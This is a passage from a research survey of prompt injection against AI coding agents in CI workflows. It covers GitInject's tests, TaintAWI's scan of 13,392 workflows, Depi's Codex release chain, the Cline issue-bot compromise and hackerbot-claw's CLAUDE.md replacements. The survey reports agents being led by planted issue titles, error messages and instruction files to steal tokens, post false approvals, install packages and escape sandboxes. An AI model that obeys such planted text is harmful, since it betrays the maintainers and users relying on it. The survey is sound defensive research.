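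GitInject nearly counted another false alarm as a real attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used to suggest attacks, proposed hiding instructions in the error message of a failing test. A workflow that repairs failed tests would pass the message to its agent, which would then move a release label to unreviewed code. Anyone relying on that label would have received the attacker's version. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. The workflow never started when the attack came from an outsider's fork, because GitHub then leaves out information that the workflow checks for. The researchers dropped the attack from their results, but a simulation without that GitHub rule would have shown a serious vulnerability.

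The 10 out of 14 figure is not a general error rate for AgentDojo, because the researchers chose the tasks and more than half of them needed a feature that AgentDojo does not simulate. AgentDojo is still useful for comparing how readily different models follow planted text, but a good score there doesn't show that a project's own workflow is safe.

### GitLab and Hugging Face

The attack should not depend on GitHub, because automation on other sites also copies a proposed change to a machine and starts an agent there. Isbarov and colleagues adapted two of the Claude Code attacks to GitLab and Hugging Face, keeping each attack's goal and how they judged its success.

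| Attack and where the request appeared | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted review, CLAUDE.md | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Corrupted review, description | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Token theft, CLAUDE.md | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Token theft, description | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The instruction file worked every time on all three sites. On Hugging Face, the description alone was also enough to steal the token. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gave the description as much authority as the owner's guidance, but they did not inspect the agent's internals to check.

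GitInject used its own workflows for GitLab and Hugging Face, and both ran Claude Code. The results therefore don't apply to GitLab Duo (the assistant that Legit Security attacked) or to other companies' agents on those sites.

### Five runs per test, and what has changed since

Five runs are too few to establish that a model is safe. Isbarov and colleagues calculate the uncertainty with the Wilson score interval, a standard formula for the range of true success rates that fits a given result. For an attack that fails in all *n* runs, the upper end of the 95% range is

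z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96.

With five runs, the upper limit is 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4%. An attack that failed against a model in all five runs might still succeed about four times in ten, and one that worked every time could have a true success rate as low as 56.6%. Bringing the upper limit down to 5% would take about 73 runs with no successes.

The uncertainty matters most for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. An attack that works one time in five has a 33% chance of failing in all five tests, and a real attacker can keep opening pull requests. The difference between instruction files and descriptions is better supported, because it appeared in six of the nine models and persisted across the paraphrases.

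The workflows may also have changed. The researchers reported the successful attacks to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before releasing them with GitInject, and they warn that any result may now be out of date.

Anthropic's Claude Code Action already replaced a pull request's `.mcp.json` file and `.claude` folder with the project's own copies. *fix* (mahangu, 2026), a change that an outside contributor proposed to the action in April, shows that by then the action did the same for CLAUDE.md in the main folder. An outsider's attack that adds a CLAUDE.md file there should therefore fail against a version with this protection. The protection did not yet cover CLAUDE.md files in subfolders, which Claude Code also loads, and mahangu proposed extending it to them. Anthropic warns in its security guidance that the separate "base" version of the action, which some maintainers use to build their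 own workflows, does not replace any of these files.

AGENTS.md may be another gap, since it was not on the list of protected files in April. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* found 1,540 repositories in which CLAUDE.md mainly refers the agent to AGENTS.md. In such a repository, the action would restore the owner's CLAUDE.md, which would send the agent to the pull request's version of AGENTS.md. GitInject did not test this combination.

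Vendors also keep adding new kinds of files that can instruct an agent. Gemini CLI loads custom commands from files in the repository, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues did not test these files either, but a workflow that blocks only Markdown files would not block them.

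## TaintAWI: a survey of 13,392 workflows

GitInject attacked five workflows that vendors had published as examples, so its results don't show how many real projects are open to attack. Aikido had counted at least five exposed Fortune 500 companies, but that figure gives no rate either. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues provided one. They wrote TaintAWI, a program that searches workflow files for places where a stranger's text can influence an agent or a script, and ran it on 13,392 workflows. About one in 27 had such a weakness. ("AWI" stands for agentic workflow injection, the researchers' name for prompt injection through a CI workflow.)

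### Tracing a stranger's text

Taint analysis finds security flaws by tracing untrusted data through a program. The analyser marks as tainted every value that an outsider controls, and then every value copied from a tainted one. If a tainted value reaches a place where it could do harm, the analyser reports the route. It reads the program without running it, so it can check many files quickly. TaintAWI checked the whole collection in about 12 minutes.

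What the analysis finds depends on three lists:

- Sources are the values an outsider can write. TaintAWI's list includes the titles and bodies of issues and pull requests, comments, reviews, branch names and commit messages.
- Sinks are the places where those values can do harm, such as an agent's prompt or a command that edits an issue.
- Guards are checks that stop an outsider from using the route, such as a condition that lets only maintainers start the agent.

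A sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions does not count as a guard, because the model reads it alongside the attacker's text.

Ordinary taint analysis can trace an issue's title through a script that copies it, but not through a language model that reads the title and writes something new. TaintAWI therefore assumes that if tainted text enters a prompt, everything the model writes in reply is tainted. This is too cautious when the model ignores the attacker's text, but without the assumption TaintAWI found only 103 of the 496 cases the researchers eventually confirmed.

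Wang and colleagues distinguish two patterns. In Prompt-to-Agent, the outsider's text enters the prompt of an agent, which may then misuse its tools. The attack on Claude Code Security Review through a pull request's title worked this way. In Prompt-to-Script, the outsider's text influences the model's answer, and a script in a later step of the workflow acts on that answer. This can do harm even if the model has no tools.

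### The labelling workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository

Both patterns occur in a workflow that OpenAI used in the public repository for Codex, its coding agent, to label new issues as bugs, feature requests and so on. OpenAI's *Issue Labeler*, in a copy from April 2026, runs in this order:

1. Someone opens an issue, which starts the workflow.
2. GitHub inserts the issue's title and body into a prompt that lists the available labels.
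3. Codex Action runs the agent on this prompt, in a job whose GITHUB_TOKEN can only read the repository's contents. The agent answers with a list of labels.
4. Another job, which has permission to edit issues, adds those labels to the issue.

By default, Codex Action checks that the user has write access. This would have made the workflow useless for bug reports from people without that access, so OpenAI had set the action to accept everyone.

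The Prompt-to-Agent path ends at step 3, where the agent reads the stranger's words alongside OpenAI's instructions. Those words may lead it to run commands on a machine that also holds an OpenAI API key.

The Prompt-to-Script path continues to step 4. The script checks that the answer contains a list, but not that the labels come from OpenAI's prompt, so the author of an issue might be able to choose its labels. An attacker could mislabel only the issue that started the run, because the script takes the issue's number from GitHub, not from the model, and prevents the shell from executing the labels.

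Google's example workflow for sorting issues had weaker checks. The model output both the labels and the number of the issue to put them on, but Google's script checked only the labels, so text in one issue could change the labels on a different issue or on a pull request. Wang and colleagues found more than 100 workflows based on this example or close variants of it.

The most dangerous of the three was a GitHub template for summarising new issues, a Prompt-to-Script case. The template used a shell command to post the model's summary as a comment. GitHub inserted the summary between single quotes before the shell read the command, so a single quote in the summary would end the quoted text and the shell could execute what followed. An outsider who could influence the wording of a summary could therefore run commands in a job with permission to write to issues. GitHub corrected the template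 in late February 2026, but the fix did not reach projects that had already copied it, and TaintAWI still found 93 workflows with the old version.

### How many workflows were open to attack

Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 actions, most of them from the AI category of GitHub's marketplace, to learn which ones expose a prompt or an answer. A language model did the initial sorting, and its entries matched the researchers' in 95.9% of fields in a sample of 100. Of the 1,033 actions, 160 ran agents, 572 used a model in a simpler way, and 301 did not use a language model. Only 21 had explicit controls on who may start them.

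Such a control was available in a larger share of workflows than the 2% suggests, because the two most popular agents are among the 21. Claude Code Action appeared in 5,212 of the workflows and Codex Action in 492, so up to 43% of the workflows used an action with the control. Maintainers can switch it off, however, as OpenAI did.

TaintAWI found a route from an outsider's text to a sink in 881 workflows. A guard blocked the route in 362 of them. In 306 of those, the only guard was built into the action. Maintainers had written an effective check of their own in the other 56.

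TaintAWI reported the remaining 519 workflows. Wang and colleagues reviewed each by hand, confirmed 496 as exploitable and rejected 23. Other people had already reported 153 of the exploitable workflows, but these were still unfixed. The other 343 were previously unknown.

The survey found 496 affected workflows out of 13,392 (3.7%), in 440 of the 10,792 repositories (4.1%). The rate in Fendley and colleagues' larger survey also works out to 3.7%, but the match is partly coincidence because they defined a vulnerable workflow more broadly.

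An average of 3.7% conceals very large differences between actions:

| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |
| Gemini CLI Action | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| Claude Code Action, "base" version | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| Codex Action | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

Although AI Inference has no shell or file-writing tools, which would usually make it the safest action in the table, it had no check on who started it, and many maintainers fed its answers to scripts that could change their repositories. This is why 419 of the 496 cases were Prompt-to-Script and only 103 were Prompt-to-Agent (26 were both). Taking away a model's tools only moves the risk elsewhere in the workflow if a script carries out the model's answers.

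Claude Code Action's figure is low partly because the action checks for write access by default. The study also leaves out flaws in the actions themselves, so a workflow that relied on this check counted as protected even if it ran a version with the GitHub App gap that RyotaK found.

### Precision and missed cases

Precision is the share of a tool's reports that are correct. TaintAWI's precision was 496 / 519, or 95.6%, so a warning from it is probably worth investigating. Precision doesn't account for vulnerable workflows that TaintAWI failed to report. If there were another 496 of them, TaintAWI would have found only half of all the cases, and its precision would still be 95.6%.

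TaintAWI's recall, the share of all existing cases that it finds, can't be calculated because nobody knows how many of the 13,392 workflows are vulnerable. To gauge what it missed, Wang and colleagues ran four other scanners and checked 100 reports from each that TaintAWI had not made. They found 13 real cases among the 400. One scanner made about 2,000 reports outside the confirmed cases, so at the same rate TaintAWI would have missed around 65 cases among those reports alone. This estimate is rough because the rate probably differs between scanners, and the sample could not include cases that all five tools missed.

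The best of the other four scanners found 78 of the 496 confirmed cases, because all four stopped their analysis at the prompt and could not detect what a script did with the answer. The comparison favours TaintAWI, which found all 496 by definition, but it still suggests that maintainers who rely on a conventional scanner could miss most such cases.

Wang and colleagues recommend giving the agent only an issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This prevents an outsider's text from appearing as part of the maintainer's prompt, but a workflow that follows the advice can pass TaintAWI's scan and remain vulnerable. The scan would find no tainted text entering the prompt, even though the agent would still read the outsider's text. Aikido had got agents to leak tokens through text they fetched themselves.

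### What "exploitable" meant

The researchers confirmed the cases by reading the workflows, without attacking them. They checked whether an outsider could supply the text and start the run, and whether the text could then reach a sink without an effective guard. They did not test whether the model would follow instructions in the text. In GitInject's tests, most of the newer models refused instructions in the ordinary text of a pull request or issue, so a Prompt-to-Agent attack on some of these workflows might fail. A Prompt-to-Script attack may require less of the model, such as including a particular word in a summary, which it may be less likely to refuse.

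Exploitable cases also varied widely in severity. In 391 of them, the attacker could influence a change on GitHub, which might be only a label or a comment. In 307, the attacker could reach shell commands or other tools. The categories overlap, and the study does not report how many cases would have exposed a credential.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that missing secrets or failing runs can make a route unusable in practice. This matters most for pull requests, because they treated public pull-request triggers as open to outsiders unless a guard blocked them, even though GitHub limits forks under `pull_request`.

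### The share that concerned pull requests

Issues were the most common source, with 429 cases (86.5%). Pull request titles or descriptions were a source in 50 cases, or 10.1% of the confirmed cases and 0.4% of all workflows. Comments and reviews were a source in 24 cases, and branch names and commit messages in 18. Some of these may also have involved pull requests, so the total involving pull requests is at most 92 cases (18.5%).

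The number of vulnerable review bots is probably lower still, since a workflow can read a pull request for reasons other than review. Judging by their file names, the pull-request workflows whose maintainers responded included some that sort pull requests, spot unrelated changes or write commit messages.

However, the study undercounts the dangers specific to code review. TaintAWI's sources are text that GitHub supplies with an event, which doesn't include the files in a pull request. It would therefore not have flagged a workflow for letting an outsider add a CLAUDE.md file, as in GitInject's attacks. The collection also contains no hosted services such as CodeRabbit. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how many review bots an outsider could attack, though it is good evidence that careless handling of GitHub issues is common.

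### Reporting the flaws to maintainers

Of the 343 new cases, Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 in repositories that had stars (GitHub's bookmarks) or had run a workflow successfully. They could formally report only 85 of these, because the other 102 were in repositories with no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities. For those 102, they withheld the details and asked the maintainers to set up a private channel.

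The researchers had received 26 replies by the time they published. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the cases, and two of the fixes already had CVE identifiers, one for the medical-imaging software nnUNet and one for the model-training software XTuner. The other two replies only acknowledged the report. One was about Google's example workflow, which Google has since changed, and the other was about the labelling workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository.

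Fewer than a third of the formal reports had received a reply, even if every reply concerned one of them. A missing reply doesn't mean the maintainer rejected the finding, and some maintainers may have fixed a workflow without answering. But 102 cases were held up for lack of a private channel, so many of the workflows probably remained vulnerable.

### From an issue label towards a Codex release

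OpenAI's labelling workflow came up again on 11 November 2026 in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026). Worty and Madder are the pseudonyms of Pierre Martin and Garance de la Brosse, who work for the security company Depi. Depi's scanner had flagged the workflow, and some customers thought the warning was a false alarm. Martin and de la Brosse had started working together about six months earlier, so the workflow was apparently still vulnerable around or after the time Wang and colleagues published.

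TaintAWI's analysis stops at the point where an agent might follow a stranger's instructions, and the study expressly excludes sandbox escapes. Depi tried to find out how much further an attacker could get. The target was the official Codex package on npm, a site for installing JavaScript software, where developers download the package millions of times a month.

Antipov (2026) describes the whole plan in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, a report for the Russian news site SecurityLab. Text in an issue would get the agent to run commands that break out of Codex's sandbox and take two tokens from the memory of the program that runs the job. The attacker would use those tokens to plant a file in the cache, where GitHub keeps files for later runs to reuse. A build workflow with more privileges would then load the file and execute it during its tests. This use of the cache, called cache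 poisoning, also played a part in the compromise of the coding agent Cline.

Finally, the attacker would create a fake Codex release. If a maintainer deleted it, the deletion would start a workflow the attacker had prepared, which could obtain an OIDC identity token. npm accepts such a token in place of a permanent password, so the attacker could have published a malicious version of Codex.

According to Antipov, Depi showed in its own test environment that the agent would run Depi's commands and that Depi could extract the tokens. Depi did not confirm that it could release a malicious version. This evidence supports a narrower claim than Worty and Madder's statement that the flaw "allowed us to gain control over the publishing pipeline" for the real package.

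The sandbox mode also makes the full attack uncertain. According to Antipov, OpenAI's public workflow ran the agent in a read-only sandbox, while Depi tested its escape in a mode that allows writing to the working folder. However, the April copy of the workflow doesn't set a sandbox mode, and Wiz had found that Codex Action let the agent write to that folder by default, so OpenAI may have used the weaker mode at least part of the time. *Codex GitHub Action*, OpenAI's documentation for the action, also warns maintainers not to "rely on read-only alone to protect secrets".

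The cache step is also uncertain. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that, since 26 June, a workflow that outsiders can trigger gets only read access to the cache of the project's default branch. A workflow that starts when anyone opens an issue appears to fall under this restriction, so the step should have stopped working in its original form by the time Depi published. It remains unproven whether the step worked earlier in OpenAI's repository.

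Even the part that Depi demonstrated matters to maintainers, because OpenAI had followed much of the standard advice. It had given the agent's job a token with read-only access to the code and put the permission to edit issues in a separate job. The token's permissions were therefore a poor guide to what an attacker might reach once they could run commands on the machine.

Depi reported the attack through Bugcrowd, a bug bounty service. OpenAI fixed the configuration, let Depi publish, and paid an initial $1,000. The final assessment was still pending in mid-November, and there was no CVE identifier or severity score. Antipov found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the npm package, so Codex users did not need to do anything.

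In the public workflow, OpenAI replaced the agent with a direct request to a model that has no tools for running commands. This removes the Prompt-to-Agent path that Depi's attack depended on. The model must still read the stranger's issue to label it, so an attacker may be able to make it choose the wrong label.

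## Attacks on live projects in 2026

Someone published an unauthorised release of Cline, one of the coding agents in GitInject's tests, almost nine months before Depi described a possible route to a malicious Codex release. The attacker most likely got in through an AI bot that sorted issues.

Most of the cases so far were researchers' demonstrations. In 2026, others attacked live projects and used some of the credentials they stole. Most of these attacks did not involve an AI agent on the victim's side.

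### Cline's issue bot and the npm release

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that ran Claude Code Action whenever someone opened an issue. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that the workflow let any GitHub user start the agent and gave the agent a shell. The bot sorted and answered issues and did not review code. (Cline later told the researcher who found the flaw that it had removed its "issue/PR bot review workflows", so it may have run a bot on pull requests too, but both published accounts place the flaw in the issue workflow.)

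That researcher was Adnan Khan. Writing as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, Khan describes how a single issue could lead from the bot to Cline's releases:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title looks like an error message and tells the agent to install a helper package. The workflow pastes the title into the agent's prompt.
2. The agent installs the package. It appears to come from Cline's own repository, but it is really in the attacker's fork. Its installation script runs automatically, so the model has no chance to inspect it.
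3. The script fills the project's build cache with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub deletes older entries to make room, and the script puts altered files in their place.
4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, another workflow builds Cline's nightly test version. It loads the altered files, which then run alongside the tokens for publishing Cline.

The bot's GITHUB_TOKEN could only read the code and edit issues, and the only secret directly at risk was an Anthropic API key. But the job shared a cache with the nightly workflow. The third step would have been much slower before November 2025, when GitHub began removing excess cache entries immediately instead of once a day.

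The nightly tokens could also publish production releases, because extension marketplaces tie a token to the publisher and Cline used the same npm package for both kinds of release. Cline's workflow for production releases required a maintainer's approval, but someone with a nightly token could publish without using that workflow.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private channel and by email, and tried three more times to reach Cline over the next five weeks. Cline did not act until Khan published the details on 9 February. It then removed the workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked every old token.

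Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. It had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. It found no unauthorised releases of its editor extensions.

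The harm was small because the attacker chose to add something harmless. The attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware to everyone who updated the program that night.

### How much of the Cline attack is proven

The first and last steps of the attack are well established. Khan reproduced the prompt injection in a mirror of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command in every attempt. Cline accepts that the workflow was vulnerable. It also confirms that someone published version 2.3.0 with a compromised token.

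The evidence for what happened in between is circumstantial. From 31 January to 3 February, Cline's nightly workflows failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised as a sign of Cacheract, Khan's open-source cache-poisoning tool. An attacker had probably tampered with the cache. Khan considered the issue bot the most obvious way in but wrote that the entry point was unclear. Cline explains what an attacker could have done but does not identify an issue that triggered the attack or trace the theft of the token.

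Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states more definitely that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw. This is likely, because the bot was open to everyone and the failures fit the method Khan had described. But nobody has published the issue or the log that would prove it. According to an update reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan was not behind the attack and the tests took place only on the mirror.

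Cline has since removed the bot, stopped using the cache in workflows that publish releases, and replaced its permanent npm tokens with short-lived ones. It also now tests that revoked credentials no longer work. Qodo's stolen AWS key still worked months after Amiet reported it, which suggests that other companies need the same check.

### hackerbot-claw's attacks on nine repositories

Ten days after the Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking well-known projects. According to Pillar Security, the account claimed in its profile to be an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5. The profile also had an automatically updated scoreboard and addresses for cryptocurrency payments.

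One target was the monitoring company Datadog. Its researchers Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, used GitHub's activity log to count 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, describes seven of the targets for StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for CI. The main results were:

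| Project | Entry point | AI agent targeted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Altered checking script in a pull request | No | Ran code and stole a GITHUB_TOKEN with write access |
| Trivy | Altered set-up step in a pull request | No | Stole a long-lived token and took over the repository |
| akri | Altered version script in a pull request | No | Ran code |
| datadog-iac-scanner | Commands in a file's name | No | Ran code and pushed a harmless commit |
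| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Commands in a branch's name | No | Probably ran code |
| RustPython | Commands in a branch's name | No | Ran part of the command, which then failed |
| datadog-agent | Instructions in two issues | Yes, an issue bot | Agent refused |
| ambient-code | Replaced CLAUDE.md in two pull requests | Yes, a review bot | Agent refused |

Sharma puts the number of successes at four, five and six in different places, mostly depending on what counts as a success. The attacker's code certainly ran in four projects and probably in Microsoft's. RustPython's workflow began to run the command but could not decode it.

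The attack on Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner, did the most damage. A workflow using `pull_request_target` ran the attacker's version of a set-up step and exposed a personal access token, a credential that belongs to a user and remains valid after the job ends. Nineteen minutes later, the attacker used the token to push a commit. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, reported that the attacker also made the repository private, replaced it with an empty one, deleted years of releases and uploaded a suspicious file to Trivy's editor extension. In another attack on Trivy that spring, a group called TeamPCP used compromised credentials to publish malicious versions, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026).

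Khan alerted other researchers to the campaign, and StepSecurity published its analysis on 1 March. Robinson (2026) rated the threat high in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an advisory dated the same day and sent to an OpenSSF mailing list.

### The attempt to replace CLAUDE.md

The attack on ambient-code was a live version of the instruction-file attack in GitInject. hackerbot-claw's first pull request replaced the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions for the AI reviewer to add a comment to the README, commit and push the change, and post a review saying the pull request was approved and ready to merge. A second pull request disguised its instructions as ordinary review guidelines.

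The project's workflow made this easy because it ran on `pull_request_target`, checked out the fork's files, accepted every GitHub user, and had a token with write access to the code. Claude Code Action printed a warning that it was skipping the permission check, then continued. The run's log shows that the agent loaded the attacker's CLAUDE.md.

The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, detected the prompt injection both times. Instead of following the instructions, it posted reviews that began with a warning and recommended closing the pull requests. The second review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39. The project later disabled the workflow.

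Sharma credits the workflow's tool limits as a second barrier. The agent could view pull requests, list issues and post comments, but it could not edit files or use `git`, so it could not have made the commit. It could still have posted the false approval with its permitted comment command, and only the model's refusal protected the project from that.

That refusal is encouraging, but it came after only two attempts. Hamsen and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that an attacker who gets 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against Claude Sonnet 4.5. GitInject's instruction files had also worked against Sonnet 4.5, so a project that had not updated its model might have fared worse.

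Datadog's issue bot also ran on Claude and also refused the attacker's instructions. The attacker used one planted text to try to make it label every open issue, and another to try to get added to CODEOWNERS, the file that assigns reviewers to parts of a project. The texts referred to specific defences in Datadog's prompt, so the attacker had apparently read the workflow first. Hamsen and colleagues say that even a successful injection would not have exposed any sensitive secrets or let the attacker change the code.

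### An alert that came after the code had run

Datadog noticed the attack on its other repository through BewAIre, an internal system that uses a language model to classify code changes as harmless or malicious. The alert arrived 33 seconds after hackerbot-claw opened its first pull request and 16 seconds after the vulnerable workflow tried to run a command hidden in a file name. That command failed, but a corrected version in another pull request ran 18 minutes later and pushed a commit to a new branch.

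The warning was correct but came too late, as with CodeRabbit's review of Amiet's pull request. Datadog avoided serious harm because its rules kept the attacker from changing the main branch or any release tags, and because the job had no important secrets. Datadog merged a fix about eleven hours after the first pull request.

### Mass campaigns against ordinary workflow mistakes

The attackers who targeted Claude had to write instructions for particular bots. Others sent hundreds of similar pull requests and relied on some projects having a known mistake in their workflows.

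Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* traces the prt-scan campaign to 11 March 2026. The attacker searched for workflows that used `pull_request_target`, put malicious code in a file that the project's CI was likely to run, and opened a pull request titled "ci: update build configuration". This was an ordinary pwn request and did not require the target to use an AI agent. The attacker probably used AI to write the code, since later versions adapted to each project's programming language and testing tools.

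Six accounts opened well over 500 pull requests in six waves. The last account opened more than 475 of them in 26 hours. The security researcher Charlie Eriksen reported the campaign publicly on 2 April, and Wiz then found the earlier waves, which had gone unreported for three weeks.

Wiz analysed about 450 attempts and found that fewer than 10% succeeded. Most victims were small hobby projects that lost only a temporary GitHub credential. Larger targets such as Sentry and NixOS blocked the attack, for example by requiring approval for first-time contributors or limiting who could start a workflow. The attacker also misunderstood GitHub's permissions and wasted much of the code on steps that needed write access.

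Even so, the attacker stole AWS, Cloudflare and Netlify credentials and compromised 106 versions of two npm packages. Part of the malicious code kept searching the runner's memory for up to ten minutes to catch secrets that the job loaded later. It looked for names including OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini. The attacker could therefore have stolen a review bot's model key if the bot shared a job with the vulnerable step, although the attacker was not trying to manipulate the bot.

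According to the developer blog rulestack, the security company Radware found a smaller campaign of 83 issues, pull requests and comments with commands hidden in HTML, aimed at CI in 61 repositories. These were attempts, not successful break-ins. The blog attributes the exposure to a workflow mistake and offers a 30-line check for it.

By November, the attacks were far larger. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that attackers used 4,837 compromised accounts to open pull requests across 61,764 repositories. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* describes what appears to be the same campaign. The attackers opened harmless-looking pull requests, then pushed a malicious script directly to projects' default branches. The script stole secrets when GitHub Actions ran it, and the attackers quickly reversed their changes.

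### Why no confirmed theft through a review bot is weak evidence

None of these incident reports describes a confirmed theft through an AI bot that reviewed pull requests. Amiet's attack on CodeRabbit was a demonstration.

Attackers may have had easier options than attacking review bots. A pwn request works without persuading a model, and the prt-scan attacker could send the same basic attack to hundreds of projects. GitHub's limits on forks also keep strangers from reaching many review bots, so the lack of reported thefts partly reflects a real limit on the danger.

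But a theft through a review bot could easily go unnoticed. Cline's nightly builds failed for several days, and an outsider, Khan, recognised the signs of an attack. Two days after Khan published, Cline audited its releases and found nothing wrong, because the thief had not yet used the npm token. If a model key were stolen, the owner might never see anything as visible as an unauthorised release, only a larger bill.

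hackerbot-claw, the best-documented attacker, made no effort to hide. It kept a public scoreboard, used emoji as branch names and boasted in Trivy's README. By contrast, the people behind the November campaign reversed their changes, and a thief who used a review bot could similarly edit the pull request's title afterwards.

Investigators may also have less evidence than they did in February. The ordinary log left out Claude's reasoning, so Sharma could reconstruct how Claude recognised the false CLAUDE.md only because Claude Code Action had published a summary of the agent's work. Anthropic has since turned that summary off by default. With a hosted bot, outsiders would have even less evidence, since the server's logs belong to the vendor.

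## GitHub's changes to workflow permissions and bot approvals

Many of the attacks on live projects worked because GitHub gave credentials or a shared cache to workflows that strangers could start. GitHub has since changed several of the defaults that allowed this. In 2026 it also released its own system for running agents in workflows and began letting an AI reviewer's approval count towards merging a pull request.

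| Change | Start | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of workflow runs on newcomers' pull requests | April 2021 | On by default |
| Read-only GITHUB_TOKEN by default | February 2023 | New projects only |
| `pull_request_target` always uses the default branch | 8 December 2025 | All projects |
| Checkout action blocks fork code under risky triggers | 18 June 2026 | Version 7 first, then supported older versions |
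| Central rules on who and what can start workflows | 18 June 2026 (preview) | Projects whose administrators write such rules |
| Read-only cache for runs that outsiders can start | 26 June 2026 | All projects on github.com |
| Approval of suspicious workflow runs | 28 July 2026 | Public repositories |
| `pull_request_target` blocked unless expressly allowed | Scheduled for 2 December 2026 | Public repositories |

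### Token permissions and approval of runs

A read-only default limits what an attacker can do with a stolen GITHUB_TOKEN. At laos, the blockchain project whose review bot Amiet examined, this default would have stopped an attacker from changing the build script. But GitHub did not change the setting for existing projects such as laos, and GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) still advised maintainers to change it themselves. A read-only token doesn't protect stored secrets such as a model key, and a review workflow has to request some write access to post its comments.

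GitHub (2021) began holding workflow runs on first-time contributors' pull requests until a collaborator with write access had reviewed the changes. Each approval covers only the current commit, so an attacker can't get harmless code approved and then replace it without another approval. But the title and description aren't part of a commit, so an attacker could still add instructions to the description after the approval and before the agent fetches the text. Fendley and colleagues had described this kind of late change. The default also applies only to first-time contributors, so an attacker can avoid the approval requirement by first getting a trivial fix merged.

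GitHub has also loosened this check for its own coding agent, Copilot. An option from March 2026 lets projects skip approval for workflows on Copilot's pull requests (CurrentStack, *GitHub Actions Copilot Approval Changes and CI Trust Governance*). If hidden instructions in an issue steered Copilot, as in Guan's demonstration, a project that had turned this option on might run the resulting code before anyone read it.

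### `pull_request_target` and the checkout action

Before December 2025, GitHub ran the version of a `pull_request_target` workflow on the branch that the pull request targeted, which an outsider could choose. If a project fixed a vulnerable workflow on its default branch but left the old version on a release branch, an outsider could run the old version by opening a pull request against the release branch. GitHub says that attackers had exploited such outdated workflows. It now always uses the version on the default branch, so a project only needs to fix the workflow there.

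The same update closed a gap in environments, which are groups of secrets that a maintainer can reserve for certain branches. GitHub used to check the branch restriction against the pull request's own branch, and now checks it against the version of the project on which the workflow runs. Neither change helps if the current workflow on the default branch is vulnerable, and hackerbot-claw stole Trivy's token through such a workflow almost three months later.

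The June 2026 change to the checkout action addresses that mistake more directly. Under `pull_request_target`, version 7 fails if the workflow tries to check out a fork's proposed changes in one of the usual ways. It does the same under `workflow_run`, which starts one workflow in response to another, if a pull request started the first. This blocks the most common form of pwn request. It should also block many attacks through instruction files, because an agent can't load an outsider's CLAUDE.md if the file never reaches the runner. The ambient-code workflow that hackerbot-claw targeted would probably have stopped at the checkout step, before Claude had to recognise the attack.

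GitHub planned to extend the block to older versions of the action on 16 July but postponed this the day before. By 30 July, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*, workflows that named only a supported major version, such as version 4, had received the block automatically. Maintainers who had pinned the action to an exact version had to update it themselves, and version 1 did not get the block.

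GitHub lists several gaps in the block. A workflow can still fetch the fork's files with a Git command or GitHub's command-line tool. The block doesn't apply to `issue_comment`, the trigger behind many bots that respond to a mention. Maintainers can also switch it off with a setting that GitHub gave a name containing "unsafe" so that reviewers would notice it. These gaps matter more for agents than for ordinary checks, because an agent with a shell may fetch the files without being told to. The block also doesn't stop an attack through a pull request's title, which doesn't involve the checkout action.

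GitHub's block on the trigger itself, scheduled for 2 December, would stop such a title from reaching a bot that has secrets. But a maintainer who wants a bot to review strangers' code has a reason to allow the trigger again, so the block will mostly protect projects that use `pull_request_target` without needing it.

Large organisations can also set workflow rules centrally. In its March roadmap, GitHub (2026) argued that maintainers could not be expected to reason about security one workflow file at a time across thousands of repositories. In June, GitHub (2026) released a preview that lets administrators list the people and events that may start workflows. An organisation could use it to forbid `pull_request_target` everywhere, or to stop someone with repository access from adding a workflow that runs on an unapproved event. An approved event can still start a badly written workflow. The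 roadmap also included more narrowly scoped secrets, which were slower to arrive. Canadian Web Hosting, a hosting company, summarised their timetable as a preview in three to six months.

### The shared cache and stolen credentials

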